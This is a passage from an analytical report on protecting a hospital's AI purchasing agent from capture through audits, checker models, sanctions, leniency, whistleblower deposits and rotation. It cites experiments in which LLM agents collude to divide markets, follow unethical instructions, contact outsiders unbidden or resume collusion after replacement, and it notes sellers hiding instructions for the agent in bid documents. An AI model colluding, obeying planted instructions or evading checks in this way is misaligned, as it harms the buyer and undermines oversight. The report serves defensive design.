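Speeding up reviews may not help if reviewers notice less. With an assistant that halves the time per audit, the hospital could review 200 awards instead of 100. But if the share of captured awards that reviewers recognise fell from 50% to 25%, they would still find only 1.5 cases a year. If the share fell further, they would find fewer cases than before.

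The hospital can measure the effect by giving one group of reviewers the AI's suggestions and another only the documents, and planting known cases of capture in both groups' files. About 42 planted cases per group would give it an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the recognition rate from 70% to 40%. Planted cases may also keep reviewers alert. If 3% of awards involve capture, reviewers would otherwise see only about one case in every 33 files and could easily stop expecting any.

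In ordinary audits, the reviewer should read the specification and the offers and write down a preferred supplier before seeing the purchasing agent's choice and reasons. An AI assistant can help from the start by finding documents or converting scans into text, but the reviewer should not see its opinion about whether the award was sound until they have written down their own choice.

### Hiding the price of a bribe

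A seller can also try to bribe the reviewer. Choosing reviewers at random makes this harder, because the seller cannot know in advance whom to bribe. However, the seller may find out who the reviewer is once the audit has begun.

In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2018) propose keeping secret how much a reviewer stands to lose by lying. Suppose a seller gains 4,000 euros from an overcharge but pays a penalty of 10,000 if the reviewer reports it. The hospital detects a false report 20% of the time, and the reviewer then loses a bonus. If every reviewer has the same bonus, it must be 20,000 euros to deter bribery. Lying then costs the reviewer 4,000 euros on average, so the seller would have to spend its whole gain on the bribe.

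Now suppose the hospital secretly promises 20,000 euros to 40% of its reviewers and nothing to the rest. The seller has two unattractive choices:

- A bribe of just over 4,000 euros works on everyone but leaves no profit.
- A tiny bribe works on 60% of reviewers, but the other 40% report the overcharge. The expected penalty is 0.4 × 10,000 = 4,000 euros, which again cancels the gain.

The average bonus falls from 20,000 euros to 8,000 without weakening deterrence. Spreading the bonuses over many amounts, in the best proportions, would reduce the average to about 4,700.

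The hospital could get the same effect by varying how often it rechecks each reviewer's work, which staff would probably accept more readily than secret differences in pay. It would have to tell each reviewer their own rate and keep that rate secret from sellers. Ortner and Chassang compare this to an operation in New York in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors, so contractors could no longer tell whether an inspector would take a small bribe.

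The scheme fails if reviewers can prove their terms to a seller, because those with nothing to lose could then advertise that fact. It can also backfire when reviewers already differ in honesty in ways that sellers can't see. In that case, whether extra secrecy helps depends on how quickly the number of reviewers willing to take a bribe grows with its size, which the hospital is unlikely to know. Ortner and Chassang also warn against judging such a scheme by the total number of reported cases, because reports can rise while wrongdoing falls, or the reverse. A hospital with a handful of reviewers would therefore do better to assign them at random and have a second person repeat some of their audits.

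### Combining the lottery with risk scores

Choosing every audit at random wastes much of the reviewers' time on awards that give no cause for suspicion. In the earlier transcript example, 133 of the hospital's 2,000 awards were flagged, and 36 of those were captured. Of the 1,867 unflagged awards, 24 were captured. The table compares ways of dividing 100 audits between the two groups, assuming that reviewers always recognise capture. The last column shows the results if sellers learn to avoid the flags, so that all 60 captured awards are unflagged.

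| Choice of 100 audits | Captured awards found | Chance of audit for an unflagged award | Captured awards found once sellers avoid flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| All by lot from all awards | 3 | 5% | 3 |
| 50 flagged, 50 unflagged | 14 | 2.7% | 1.6 |
| 80 flagged, 20 unflagged | 22 | 1.1% | 0.6 |
| 100 flagged | 27 | 0% | 0 |

Auditing only flagged awards at first finds nine times as many cases as a pure lottery, but it finds none once sellers have adapted. The hospital would then mistake the fall from 27 cases to none for the end of capture. Of the audits in the table, only those of unflagged awards can show whether capture has ended or sellers have adapted.

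Chile's comptroller used a mixture for similar reasons. It concentrated on bodies that were large or at high risk of breaking the rules, but also audited some small, low-risk ones so that none felt safe from an audit.

A mixed sample can still measure capture if the hospital selects awards at random within each group and weights the results. With 50 audits in each group, each captured award found in the flagged group represents 133/50, or about 2.7 awards, and each one found in the unflagged group represents 1,867/50, or about 37. If the audits found 14 captured awards in the flagged group and one in the unflagged group, the estimate would be about 75 captured awards, with half of that total coming from the single unflagged case. A second reviewer should check that case's file before the hospital draws any conclusion from it.

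The hospital can reasonably start by splitting its audits evenly between flagged and unflagged awards, since it doesn't know how good its flags are or how fast sellers will adapt. If a year or two of audits finds almost nothing among the unflagged awards, it can shift some of those audits to flagged ones. It should always audit some unflagged awards, and it should keep the split secret from suppliers and the agent.

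## Which other anti-corruption tools still work on software

Organisations had tools against corrupt buyers long before they bought through software. They fine or exclude dishonest suppliers, pardon the first conspirator to confess, pay informants and move officials between posts. They also make bidders sign promises, ask staff to declare their interests and let losing bidders complain. Most of these tools were designed for human buyers with something to lose.

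*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) is the fullest published account of how such tools might carry over to AI agents. It proposes AI versions of the tools but doesn't test them. It mostly concerns collusion among peers, such as sellers that fix prices together, whereas capture involves a buyer's agent and a seller, and sometimes only the seller has anything to gain.

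### What each tool relies on

To judge whether an anti-corruption tool transfers to software, the hospital group can identify the human trait it relies on and ask who still has that trait. A fine works only on someone who fears losing money. Debarment works only on an offender with a lasting identity, since any other offender will return under a new name. Rotation works by breaking personal ties, and a signed promise works partly by appealing to conscience. Leniency for confessing is useless to someone who does not know that anything was wrong.

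| Feature | Purchasing agent | People and firms that operate it | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of loss | Only if training or instructions make it weigh losses | Yes | Yes |
| Lasting identity | No, because its operator can copy, reset or rename it | Yes | Mostly, though its owners can start a new company |
| Personal ties | Only in saved notes or training | Yes | Yes, through its sales staff |
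| Conscience | Unreliable | Varies | Varies |
| Knowledge of wrongdoing | Often none | Sometimes | Usually, unless the agent's preference is unintended |

Conscience is the hardest of these to judge. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* that AI agents were far more likely than human ones to carry out fully unethical instructions. Prohibitions written for the specific task reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Human conscience may not be a strong safeguard either. In a review of laboratory experiments on bribery, Renner (2004) concluded that rotation and the threat of punishment reduced corruption, while moral concerns had no visible effect.

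### Fines and debarment

Idowu and colleagues describe how heavy sanctions on people and companies can be. The European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros in 2016 for a long-running cartel. An Australian court fined two waste companies and barred their former chief executives from managing corporations for five years. The World Bank excluded the construction firm Colas Madagascar for two years over collusion and fraud in an airport project.

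These cases show what authorities can impose, but not how much misconduct they prevent. Laboratory evidence suggests that even a small risk of a severe penalty can deter people. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) describes an earlier experiment in which bribery fell significantly when each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings.

Idowu and colleagues suggest penalizing AI agents by lowering their scores, taking away their tools or memory, and restricting which transactions they may enter. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested such penalties on AI sellers. Two firms repeatedly decided how much of two products to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could not talk to each other, but they could collude by each leaving one product to the other.

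The researchers compared three sets of rules. In the first, the firms had no instructions about collusion. In the second, their prompts banned it. In the third, a program watched the market and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profits, and finally suspensions. The researchers ran each set of rules 90 times, across six pairings of three models. They rated collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the firms had divided the market compared with competing firms.

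| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made almost no difference to collusion on average, and two firms that both ran on GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. Penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings. Pairing models from different developers did not reliably reduce collusion under any of the rules.

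The penalties worked mostly by being imposed rather than by being threatened. The program issued 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or penalty. Firms also received regular notices explaining how to recover, for instance by making more of both products, so it is hard to separate the effect of the fines from that of clearer instructions. The program also looked for the same market patterns that the researchers used to rate collusion, so a firm that learned to satisfy the program would get a better rating. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that firms could learn to game fixed thresholds.

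Telling an agent why it was fined may matter as much as the fine. In *Sticky Collusion*, a penalty with a message naming the violation cut GPT-6-Luna's collusion rate to 19%. Without the message, the same penalty cut the rate only from 83% to 66%, a difference that could be due to chance, and it barely affected the other two models.

The *Institutional AI* result applies more directly to seller agents than to the hospital's purchasing agent. The firms were trying to increase profit, and a fine reduced it. A seller agent that knows its company will be fined has a similar reason to behave. A purchasing agent has such a reason only if the penalty lowers a score it tries to raise.

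Idowu and colleagues see attribution as the main obstacle to sanctions. Investigators can trace a human cartel's decisions to particular people, but they may never find out which part of a model's training produced a collusive result. Punishing a company for behaviour it did not program could then be arbitrary. This is less of a problem for the hospital, because its contract can require the vendor to repay any overcharge that an audit traces to the agent, whatever the cause.

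Sanctions are also harder to enforce when agents can be copied and reset. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer that responds to a sanction on "Model A" by releasing "Model A.1", with 1% of its parameters changed and a clean reputation. Debarment should therefore apply to the company and its owners, not the model's name.

Suppose a supplier wins 20 awards a year from the hospital and normally earns a 10% profit on them, or 80,000 euros. By capturing the agent on all 20, it gains another 80,000 euros. A two-year ban would cost it 160,000 euros in normal profit, but if random audits have a 40% chance of exposing the scheme, the expected cost is 64,000 euros, so overcharging is still profitable. If the hospital also recovers the year's overcharges, the expected cost rises to 96,000 euros, more than the supplier gains. A ban also removes a bidder, so where few firms can supply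 a product, recovering the money and watching the supplier more closely may be better.

### Promises and declarations

In an integrity pact, the buyer and the bidders promise to follow transparent procedures. In a certificate of independent bid determination, a bidder states that it has not consulted its competitors. The certificate cannot stop firms from talking, but Idowu and colleagues point out that it makes prosecution easier, because a false statement can be perjury. The certificate therefore works mainly through the law, so it needs a signatory whom a court can punish.

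The obvious AI version is to write a pledge of honesty into the agent's prompt, but the hospital should not count on it. The written ban in *Institutional AI* was similar and changed very little, even though it prohibited collusion, market division and holding back output, and warned the firms of possible monitoring.

Suppliers can still certify that they haven't colluded with competitors, but the usual wording needs to change. A sales director could truthfully certify that no employee had consulted a competitor, even if the company's software had exchanged prices with a rival's. The certificate should cover all software acting for the supplier and state that the supplier has not planted instructions for the hospital's agent. A supplier that never checks what its agent does could sign a false certificate in good faith, so the certificate should also commit it to keeping its agent's transcripts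 and checking a sample of them.

Conflict-of-interest declarations depend on officials knowing their own interests and reporting them honestly. Idowu and colleagues list declarations among the anti-corruption tools used on people but give no evidence of how well they work. A purchasing agent has no shares or relatives to declare. It may have a preference from its training, but it cannot reliably identify that preference, so its declaration would be worthless.

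The people and firms behind the agent can have conflicts of interest. The software vendor may receive referral fees from suppliers, sell them negotiating agents or have one of them as an investor. An administrator who edits the supplier list may have a spouse who works for a bidder. The hospital should require declarations of interest from everyone who can change the agent's settings, including the vendor's staff, and check the declarations against company registers.

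### Leniency for the first to confess

Leniency programmes promise immunity to the first cartel member that confesses, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. In the truck cartel, MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing the scheme. The United States and many other countries have similar policies.

Idowu and colleagues propose the same race for AI agents. The first agent to stop colluding and hand over its records would escape the penalty, and those that report later would get less leniency. They also describe a 2023 proposal by Banerjee for pricing software. The first seller to break a collusive price would receive a guaranteed income if the others punished it by cutting their prices. In theory, the guarantee never has to be paid, because it makes every seller want to break the price first.

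An agent can confess only if it knows it has done something wrong. Idowu and colleagues recognise that an agent that has drifted into favouring a seller may have nothing to report. They add that agents could take turns colluding and confessing to collect the benefits, and that an agent whose operator can reset it has little reason to fear later punishment.

When a hospital replaces its purchasing administrator with software, sellers no longer face the risk that an accomplice they bribed will confess. Suppose audits expose an overcharge 2.5% of the time, and leniency creates a separate 20% chance that a bribed administrator confesses. The total risk of exposure is then 22%, and a penalty of about 18,000 euros is enough to cancel the seller's gain of 4,000 euros. Without the administrator, the penalty has to be 160,000 euros.

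Leniency can still work on the firms involved. A vendor that discovers a bias in its own agent has reason to keep quiet if reporting it means paying compensation and losing the contract. The hospital could promise to recover only the overpayments, with no further penalty, if the vendor reports the fault before anyone else finds it. It could make the same offer to suppliers that reveal a weakness they have exploited. Each firm should get this offer only once, because otherwise it could keep overcharging and confess each time to avoid a penalty.

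### Rewards for whistleblowers

Whistleblower rewards target individuals instead of companies. Idowu and colleagues cite American experience in financial regulation, which suggests that paying informants a share of the fines can substantially increase the number of good tips. EU law requires member states to provide safe reporting channels and protection from retaliation for people who report breaches of EU law.

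*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI version for teams of robots. In the simulation, ten agents shared out tasks, and some could collude to keep work for themselves or block the others. Every agent paid a deposit on joining. An agent that reported its partners before they did any damage received their deposits and stayed anonymous.

Without the deposits, the agents always colluded. With a deposit of 1,000, ten times the pay for one task, DeepSeek-V3.2's collusion rate was 63%, and it rose to 85% when informants lost their anonymity. With a deposit of 500, removing the reward for reporting raised ChatGPT-5.4's rate from 53% to 67%. The agents therefore responded to money and the risk of retaliation roughly as people might, at least when their instructions gave them an account to protect. Oddly, without the reward, DeepSeek colluded more again once the deposit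 became very large.

An accuser also had to put up a deposit, which it lost if the report proved false. Under this rule, a false report against m agents pays off if the chance that the manager believes it exceeds

1 / (m + 1).

The threshold is 50% with one accused agent but 20% with four, because the possible reward grows while the deposit at risk stays the same. Liu and colleagues assume that the manager checks whether the accused behave as predicted after a report, and so almost never accepts a false one. The hospital cannot assume this, since there is no later behaviour to check once an award is finished. It would also need the supplier or vendor to provide the deposit.

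Some models report wrongdoing without any reward, but not dependably. *ToolAlignBench* (2026) gave models routine tasks involving confidential documents, some of which contained evidence of wrongdoing. Models contacted outsiders, such as regulators or journalists, in between 0% (GPT-4o-mini) and 26.4% (Gemma-3-12B) of runs. Gemma also alerted someone inside the organisation in 51.7% of runs, while GPT-5-mini did so in 0.5%. These were mostly small models that now have successors. Still, a hospital that changed its model might unknowingly replace an agent that reported too much with one that reported nothing. The hospital could give its agent an internal address for reporting suspicions and have a person read them, but a lack of reports would not show that there was no wrongdoing.

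People are still better informants than software. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues studied people who told a human or an AI agent how much to prioritize profit over accuracy, which could come at a charity's expense. As the title indicates, observers who could report the misconduct limited the harm.

The reward has to be worth the risk to the informant's job. A 30 per cent reward would be 1,200 euros for reporting one 4,000-euro overcharge, which would tempt few people, but 72,000 euros for reporting a scheme covering all 60 captured awards. The greater difficulty is that fewer people may know about the corruption. In a corrupt human purchasing department, colleagues notice wrongdoing, whereas only one administrator may have seen the software setting that favours a seller. Separation of duties therefore also helps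 by creating witnesses.

### Rotating staff and models

Governments rotate officials to keep them from forming lasting relationships with the firms they deal with. Abbink tested this policy in a laboratory in Bonn (*Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, 2004). In each session, 18 players formed nine pairs of one firm and one official and played 30 rounds. The firm could offer the official up to nine talers, an invented currency, and an official who accepted received three times the offer.

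The official then chose between two options. The honest one paid the firm and the official 36 talers each. The other paid the firm 56 and the official 30, and cost each of the 16 other players three talers. The instructions did not mention bribery. In one version the pairs stayed together, and in the other a computer formed new pairs at random every round.

Rotating officials cut the average bribe offer by 44%, from 2.93 to 1.65 talers, and cut the share of rounds in which officials made the harmful decision by 67%, from 43.3% to 14.3%. Firms could no longer repay a helpful official in the next round, and they could not predict how a new official would act. Officials who received an offer were also less likely to return the favour.

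Later experiments also found that staff rotation reduces corruption among officials, but their results for firms were mixed. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, found that rotation did not change the share of firms offering bribes, although officials accepted fewer and made fewer harmful decisions. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries were less likely to do a favour in return for a stranger's bribe. German firms also offered fewer and smaller bribes. None of these experiments included the cost of moving people into unfamiliar jobs, which Abbink warns can be high.

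Rotating staff takes almost no effort with software. A hospital that makes 2,000 purchases a year can start a new copy of its agent, with no saved notes, for each one. This prevents any relationship with a seller that depends on the agent's memory, but it creates no uncertainty for the seller. The firms in Abbink's experiment did not know how a new official would respond, whereas a seller whose wording worked on yesterday's copy can expect it to work on today's. Rotation therefore does not protect against manipulation or a built-in preference when every copy behaves alike.

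Idowu and colleagues also suggest rotating model versions. Suppose all 60 captured awards depend on a trick that fools only one model, and the hospital picks one of three models at random for each purchase. The trick then works on about 20 awards, and the annual loss falls from 240,000 to 80,000 euros. A seller could put a trick for each model in one bid, but each failed attempt would stay in the log, where a checker or an auditor could find it. The seller would run a risk similar to that of a human briber who approaches an honest official.

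*Sticky Collusion* shows the limits of changing models. A replacement agent followed the rules once the rewards had stopped. While the rewards continued, collusion returned within five rounds in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs, 13 of 15 Gemini runs and all 15 DeepSeek runs. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the replacement came from another developer. With GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, collusion returned far more often than it formed between two entirely new agents.

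The agents in that experiment checked code, but a similar problem could arise in procurement. The hospital can replace only its own agent, while the seller's agent keeps its memory and habits. If the hospital goes on rewarding discounts from inflated opening quotes, a new agent may soon fall into the same arrangement. In the experiment, removing the cause of the collusion worked better than replacing agents. The agents had colluded because a message limit made an honest approval impossible, and once they could send complete records, they accepted almost no faulty work. The hospital should therefore look for instructions that its agent cannot follow, such as getting three quotes where only two suppliers exist.

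Rotation still makes sense for the people who set criteria and approve changes, and for the vendor's staff who manage the hospital's account. Like human buyers, they can remember favors, accept hospitality and be influenced by their career interests.

### Complaints by losing bidders

A losing bidder has money at stake and knows exactly what it offered, whether a person or a program made the award. In the White Sands dispute, all the AI reports were disclosed only because Trax sued. Albanian prosecutors suspect a kidnapping meant to stop appeals against AKSHI's tenders, which would make little sense if appeals posed no threat to a rigged award.

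The weak point of complaints is how little the losing supplier knows. Trax could not say which error had lost it the contract, and a supplier that loses to a scoring model will usually know even less. The hospital can help by giving each loser its own scores and the passages of its bid that support them. A person with access to the log should decide the complaint, because the agent that scored the bids would probably repeat its mistake.

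Most of the hospital's awards are too small to justify a lawsuit. A supplier with a 10% margin would earn 4,000 euros from an average contract, and legal fees would soon exceed that. An internal complaint therefore has to be quick and cheap to file, but this would also let software file one after every loss. If three losing bidders did so on each of the 2,000 awards, the hospital would receive 6,000 complaints a year.

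A refundable fee would discourage most of them. Suppose a successful complaint brings the supplier 4,000 euros in profit, and the supplier pays a 450-euro fee that is refunded only if it wins. With a 10% chance of success, it expects to gain 400 euros and lose 405, so a complaint is not worth making. With a 50% chance, it expects to gain 2,000 and lose 225. The fee should be lower for small suppliers, which may have a good case but little cash.

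Complaints will not reveal every kind of capture. If the right supplier wins but charges 4,000 euros too much, no rival has lost a contract it deserved. A regular supplier may also keep quiet for fear of annoying a customer, and members of a cartel will not complain about losing on purpose.

### Which tools transfer

In the table, "yes" means that the tool works directly on the agent or its awards. "Through people or firms" means that it works only if the hospital applies it to the operator, the vendor or the supplier.

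| Tool | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | Through people or firms | The agent owns nothing, but suppliers and vendors do |
| Debarment | Through people or firms | A company is harder to replace than a model's name |
| Leniency | Through people or firms | The agent may not know that it has anything to confess |
| Whistleblower rewards | Through people or firms | People want the money, while models report erratically |
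| Rotating the staff who control the settings | Through people or firms | They form ties and remember favours |
| Rotating copies of one model | No | A new copy has the same weaknesses as the old one |
| Integrity pacts and bid certificates | Through people or firms | A supplier can face punishment for a false statement |
| Written bans in the agent's instructions | No | The ban in *Institutional AI* had almost no effect |
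| Conflict-of-interest declarations | Through people or firms | The interests belong to the vendor and the staff |
| Complaints by losing bidders | Yes | The loser's motive does not depend on who made the award |
| Separation of duties | Yes | It limits what each agent knows and can do, though similar models share weaknesses |
| Logs | Yes | Software can record every step, but not deals made elsewhere |
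| Statistical screens | Yes | An overcharge shows in the prices whatever caused it |
| Random audits | Yes | They can find capture by software, though they deter only people and firms |

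## Combining the safeguards and paying for them

Suppose the hospital group needs twenty infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate, and the best honest offer is 40,000 euros. The table shows how that purchase would work under one complete design.

| Step | What the hospital does | Routes of capture it acts against |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Staff fix the requirements and weights, and someone outside the purchasing department approves them | Configuration |
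| Call for offers | Suppliers enter prices and terms in fixed fields and certify that they have planted no instructions | Manipulation |
| Negotiation | A fresh copy of the model that buys best bargains through the logging program, without seeing quality scores | Side deals, manipulation |
| Evaluation | One model rewrites the offers in a plain style, another scores quality without names or prices, and a program adds up the totals | Unintended preference, side deals, manipulation |
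| Check | Two checkers from other developers answer narrow questions, and one flag sends the award to an employee | All four, if the checkers also see the criteria from earlier purchases |
| Award | The audit firm receives the log's hash, and the losers receive their scores | Any route that cost a rival the contract |
| Afterwards | Screens compare final prices by supplier, and a lottery picks awards for a full audit | All four |

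Suppose the hospital's regular supplier wants 44,000 euros for pumps no better than a rival's. It could persuade an administrator to require a battery life that only its own pump has. The person approving the specification would see that only one known supplier qualifies, and could ask why. The supplier could also hide an instruction in its brochure, but this could raise only its own score, and the checkers could still point to a cheaper offer that met every requirement.

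The design is much weaker when the regular supplier has the best offer anyway and gets 44,000 euros for it by opening with an inflated quote. Rivals have no reason to complain, and the checkers may judge a fair price the same way the agent does. Only the price screen remains, and it would need many more awards to the same supplier to detect the overcharge.

No one seems to have tested such a design in purchasing. The nearest trial was Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which a Claude model sold snacks and other goods to the company's staff and a second agent running on the same model became its manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. When an employee proposed fixing the price of a large quantity of onions months ahead, neither agent objected,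 and a human colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Anthropic had more success when it made the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before quoting and assigned custom merchandise to a separate agent. It changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much each change helped.

### What gets through

If the early steps stop nothing, all 60 captured awards reach the checkers. With the 20% miss rate and 0.5 correlation assumed earlier, two checkers leave about 7 of those 60 undetected, at a cost of about 29,000 euros a year.

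The other 53 awards go to an employee, who may not recognise the capture. Reviewers in the earlier examples recognised it in half of their full audits, and a quick look at a flagged award is unlikely to do better. If the employee approves half of the 53, about 34 captured awards go ahead instead of 7.

The hospital can reduce this risk by not asking the employee to recognise capture. If a checker finds a cheaper offer that meets every requirement, the employee should accept it or record a reason for refusing it. If the price is in doubt, the employee should get another quote.

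Even if this works perfectly, 7 captured awards remain. If reviewers recognise half the captured awards they examine, a random audit of 100 of the 2,000 awards has about a one in six chance of finding any of the 7. On average it would identify about 700 euros in overcharges a year.

At this point the audit is mainly useful for measuring how much capture remains and revealing when the checkers fail together. Any captured award that auditors find among the passed awards is one that both checkers missed. If 7 such awards pass each year, 100 audits would find two or more only about once in 70 years. If a model update made both checkers miss all 60 captured awards, the audits would find two or more in 44% of years. Two findings in one year are therefore a good reason to suspect the checkers. Staff can alter copies of other purchases in the same way and see whether both checkers miss those too.

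An audit that finds nothing is much less informative. If the same reviewers do 100 audits in a year and find nothing, as many as 118 awards a year could still be captured, at 95% confidence. Five such years would lower that limit to about 24 a year.

### What the design costs

If a reviewer's working day costs 400 euros, an audit of two to five days costs 800 to 2,000 euros, and 100 audits cost 80,000 to 200,000 euros. The next table is also based on the assumptions that the employee spends 100 euros' worth of time on each of the 196 awards that the checkers flag, and that model fees, logging and tests cost 20,000 euros a year. It covers the favourable case, in which only 7 captured awards get through.

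| Thousands of euros a year | No safeguards | Checkers only | Checkers and 50 audits | Checkers and 100 audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcharges | 240 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Flagged awards | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Software and tests | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Audits | 0 | 0 | 40–100 | 80–200 |
| Total | 240 | 69 | 109–169 | 149–269 |

At the higher price, the design with 100 audits costs more than the capture it is meant to prevent. The checkers alone look like the best value, but only under the table's assumption that they keep working. If they failed completely, overcharges would rise by about 211,000 euros a year. The hospital would then have a 53% chance of finding a captured award within a year with 50 audits, or 78% with 100.

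Planted test cases would reveal many failures sooner and more cheaply, but only the kinds of capture the staff had thought of. The hospital could reasonably pay for 100 audits in the first year, when it does not yet know its real rate of capture, and cut to about 50 if the results are reassuring.

Audits are a much better investment for a larger buyer. A group with 20,000 similar awards would lose 2.4 million euros a year at the same rate of capture, but would need no more audits than a smaller buyer to measure that rate. Smaller hospitals that use the same agent and checkers could share the cost of an audit programme, since a fault in the software would probably affect them all.

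### Small and large purchases

Capture costs the hospital an average of 0.3% of an award's value, so a safeguard that applies to every award of a given size has to cost less than that to be worthwhile.

| Value of the award | Average loss to capture | Safeguards that this could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 500 euros | 1.50 euros | Automatic price and certificate checks, logging, screens by supplier |
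| 40,000 euros | 120 euros | Two checkers, an employee for flagged awards, an audit of one award in 20 to 40 |
| 2 million euros | 6,000 euros | Human evaluators, a full review of every award, replays of doubtful decisions |

A full review that catches half of all captured awards pays for itself on contracts above about 530,000 euros if it costs 800 euros, and on contracts above 1.3 million euros if it costs 2,000. These thresholds would be about eight times higher after accounting for what the checkers have already caught. But the hospital signs too few contracts of that size to know how well its checkers judge them.

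Statistical screens suit small, repeated purchases. The hospital may order gloves from one supplier 40 times a year, enough for a steady overcharge to show in the average price. Standard goods like these also need no quality score. A hospital that buys one scanner every few years has too few purchases for a useful average, so it needs people to examine the specification, the offers and any later price changes. A bidder that loses the scanner contract also has enough at stake to complain.

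Any threshold gives a dishonest buyer a reason to split a large order into several small ones. The hospital should therefore add up orders by supplier and product before deciding which safeguards apply.

### Different models or better ones

Choosing a weaker model for diversity costs the most in negotiation. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic found that the average price was $24.18 when its weaker model bought from its stronger one and $18.63 when the stronger model was on both sides. Differences in the goods sold may explain some of that gap. Telling an agent to bargain hard did not significantly lower the price a buyer paid, so the hospital can't count on tough instructions to make up for a weak model.

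The hospital can avoid most of this conflict by having its best purchasing agent negotiate and using the different models as checkers. A weaker checker may miss more cases and raise more false alarms, but the hospital does not lose money through weaker negotiating.

A small second checker is attractive because its errors may overlap less with those of a leading model, but it should come from a different model family than the purchasing agent. Goel and colleagues found that small judges were more strongly biased than large ones towards models similar to themselves. Even a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

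### Strict rules or good buying

Rules against capture can make honest buying worse, and most of the waste may come from honest buying. Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009), in *Active and passive waste in government spending*, distinguished two reasons why Italian public bodies overpaid for standard goods. Active waste benefits the official who makes the decision, for example through a bribe. Passive waste benefits no official and has causes such as red tape or poor knowledge of prices.

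Bandiera and colleagues separated active from passive waste by studying what happened when Italy set up Consip, a national purchasing agency that offered goods at prices it had already agreed with suppliers. Officials who profited from their own deals had reason to avoid Consip, while officials who were simply bad at buying had reason to use it. The researchers reasoned that if the bodies paying the highest prices were more likely to buy through Consip, the price differences were more likely to be passive waste. They estimated that passive waste made up 83% of the total and active waste 17%.

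According to FREE Policy Briefs' *Buyer Competence and Procurement Renegotiations*, the public bodies would have spent 21% less if they had all paid as little as the buyer at the 10th percentile of prices.

If the hospital's waste divided in the same way, its 240,000 euros of capture would come with about 1.2 million euros of passive waste. This is a rough illustration, because standard goods leave less room to disguise a bribe than consultancy does, and the Italian definition would count an AI agent's unintended preference as passive waste. Still, a safeguard that also improves ordinary buying could be worth several times what it saves on capture.

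Price benchmarks seem to do both. *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization* (Lotti, Muço and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the Italian data from 208 public bodies, including 81 health centres. After Consip entered a market, bodies that still bought on their own paid 22% less on average. The effect did not seem to depend on whether a Consip agreement was open at the time, so the researchers attribute it mainly to better information about prices. The law also played a part, because it required these bodies to use Consip's prices and quality standards as a reference, according to VoxEU.

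Most of the savings came from purchases by less competent buyers and purchases of complex goods such as laptops. Bucciol, Camboni and Valbonesi studied the price caps that Italy placed on medical devices after the press reported that hospitals were paying very different prices for the same simple syringe. According to Lotti and colleagues' summary, the caps lowered prices only for less competent buyers. A benchmark may therefore save the hospital little if its agent already knows the market well.

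Separation of duties has a less obvious drawback. FREE Policy Briefs describes a study of US federal purchasing offices that used the unexpected deaths of managers and well-paid younger staff to estimate the effect of competence. An increase of one standard deviation in an office's competence reduced cost overruns by 29% and delays by 23%. Cooperation among employees seemed to matter most, and separation of duties is designed to restrict it. The hospital can limit the harm by removing the barriers once the contract is awarded, so that whoever manages it can read what the supplier told the negotiator about delivery.

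Approval in advance can also be expensive. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat, 2021) reports an experiment with procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan. Shifting authority to the officers from the monitors who approved their purchases lowered prices by about 9% without reducing quality. The effect was larger where monitors tended to delay approvals. VoxDev's *Autonomy* concludes that checks before a purchase probably do more harm than good in many places, and that more freedom with rigorous audits afterwards may work better.

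A 9% difference in price would be worth 7.2 million euros a year to the hospital, thirty times its loss from capture. Its software can approve a purchase in minutes, so it should lose far less to delay than the Pakistani offices did. But if extra approvals raised prices by even 0.3%, they would cost as much as all the capture they are meant to prevent. The hospital should therefore let small, routine orders go ahead and check them afterwards, but require advance approval for large contracts and changes to the settings.
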